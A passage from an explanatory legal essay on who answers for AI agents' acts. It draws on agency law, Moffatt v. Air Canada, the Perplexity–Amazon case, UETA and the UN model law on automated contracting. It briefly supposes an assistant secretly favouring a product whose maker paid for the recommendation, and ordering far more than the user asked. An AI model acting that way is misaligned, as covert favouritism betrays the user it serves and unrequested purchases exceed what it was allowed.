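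Mark Riedl, a computer scientist, and Deven Desai, a legal scholar, compare agency law and AI research more directly in *AI Agents and the Law* (2025). Both fields deal with incomplete instructions. Lawyers use the idea of implied authority to cover what a principal meant but didn't spell out, while AI researchers work on value alignment to make systems do what people actually want. Riedl and Desai argue that computer scientists have thought less about loyalty and the outsiders an agent deals with, both of which are central to agency law. In *Responsible AI Agents* (2025), they argue against making software a legal person and say that humans are responsible for what it does.

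These proposals are compatible with DeMott's position, because the duties can fall on a company. Perplexity, unlike its assistant, is a legal person and can agree to act for someone. If it agreed to choose a kettle for Ruth under her direction, she could argue that it was her agent. If she was right, it would owe her loyalty and couldn't secretly favour a kettle whose manufacturer had paid for the recommendation.

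The Ninth Circuit did not decide this. Perplexity had told the court that its assistant acts at the user's direction. That would help Ruth show that she had control, but she would still have to show that the company had agreed to act on her behalf. Amazon's worry that the assistant might not choose the best price would fit more naturally into such a claim, but the claim would be Ruth's, because Perplexity would owe the duty to her and not to the shop.

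### Software that speaks for a company

Companies also use software to deal with customers, and sometimes try to deny responsibility for what it does. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia considered a wrong answer from the airline's chatbot. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and the chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. According to another page on the airline's website, he couldn't apply after travelling, and Air Canada refused him a refund.

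Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal thought this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the company's website. It also found that Moffatt had no reason to think one part of the site was more reliable than another, and that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

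The Air Canada case is a small one that doesn't bind other courts, and the claim was for careless misinformation rather than breach of contract. But like the Ninth Circuit, the tribunal didn't accept that the software itself was acting, so it looked for a person behind the software. The choice was easier in the Canadian case, because Air Canada had put the chatbot on its website to answer customers. Perplexity's users had sent the assistant to Amazon to shop, but Perplexity had built it and was still sending it instructions.

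Almost every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law under which two pieces of software, called "electronic agents", can also form a contract, even if no human knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms. Despite the name, the official commentary describes an electronic agent as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results. Under a federal law of 2000, such a contract isn't invalid just because software formed it, as long as other legal rules attribute the software's action to the person it would bind.

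The 1999 law also lets a person undo some mistakes. If Ruth types 40 instead of 4 when ordering kettles from a shop's automated system, and the system gives her no chance to correct the error, she can cancel if she acts promptly and returns the kettles. But this rule covers mistakes she makes when dealing with someone else's program, so it doesn't apply if she correctly asks her own program for four kettles and it orders forty.

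The United Nations' 2005 convention on electronic communications in international contracts similarly prevents a contract from being invalid merely because no person reviewed what an automated system did. A 2024 UN model law on automated contracting also covers attribution. The parties can agree on a procedure for deciding whose act something is. If they don't, the model law attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system to perform it.

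The model law also covers unexpected orders. Suppose Ruth's assistant orders forty kettles to a two-bedroom flat. The order counts as hers, but the shop can't rely on it if she couldn't reasonably have expected it and the shop knew or should have known that. If the assistant buys one kettle in a colour she dislikes, the rule doesn't help her, because the shop has no reason to suspect anything. The model law gives Ruth more protection against her own software than the American rule on typing errors does, but it applies only in countries that enact it.

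### Answering for a choice she wouldn't have made

None of these rules requires the software to resemble its user. Comet's assistant could buy Ruth a kettle using only her request and some screenshots, without knowing what she likes or how she chooses. It might buy the same kettle for a neighbour who typed the same words. In the Ninth Circuit's view, Ruth would still be the one who accessed Amazon, and under the UN model law the order would still be hers.

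Conversely, a stranger might secretly have a perfect imitation of Ruth use a new account in her name to order the kettle she would have chosen. Ruth would owe the shop nothing unless she ratified the purchase.

A court can attribute an act to someone without finding that she wanted it or deserves moral blame for it. Air Canada had to pay Moffatt although nobody there had meant to mislead him. Similarly, if Ruth asks for any kettle under $50 and the assistant picks a red one, she may have to pay for it even though she hates red.
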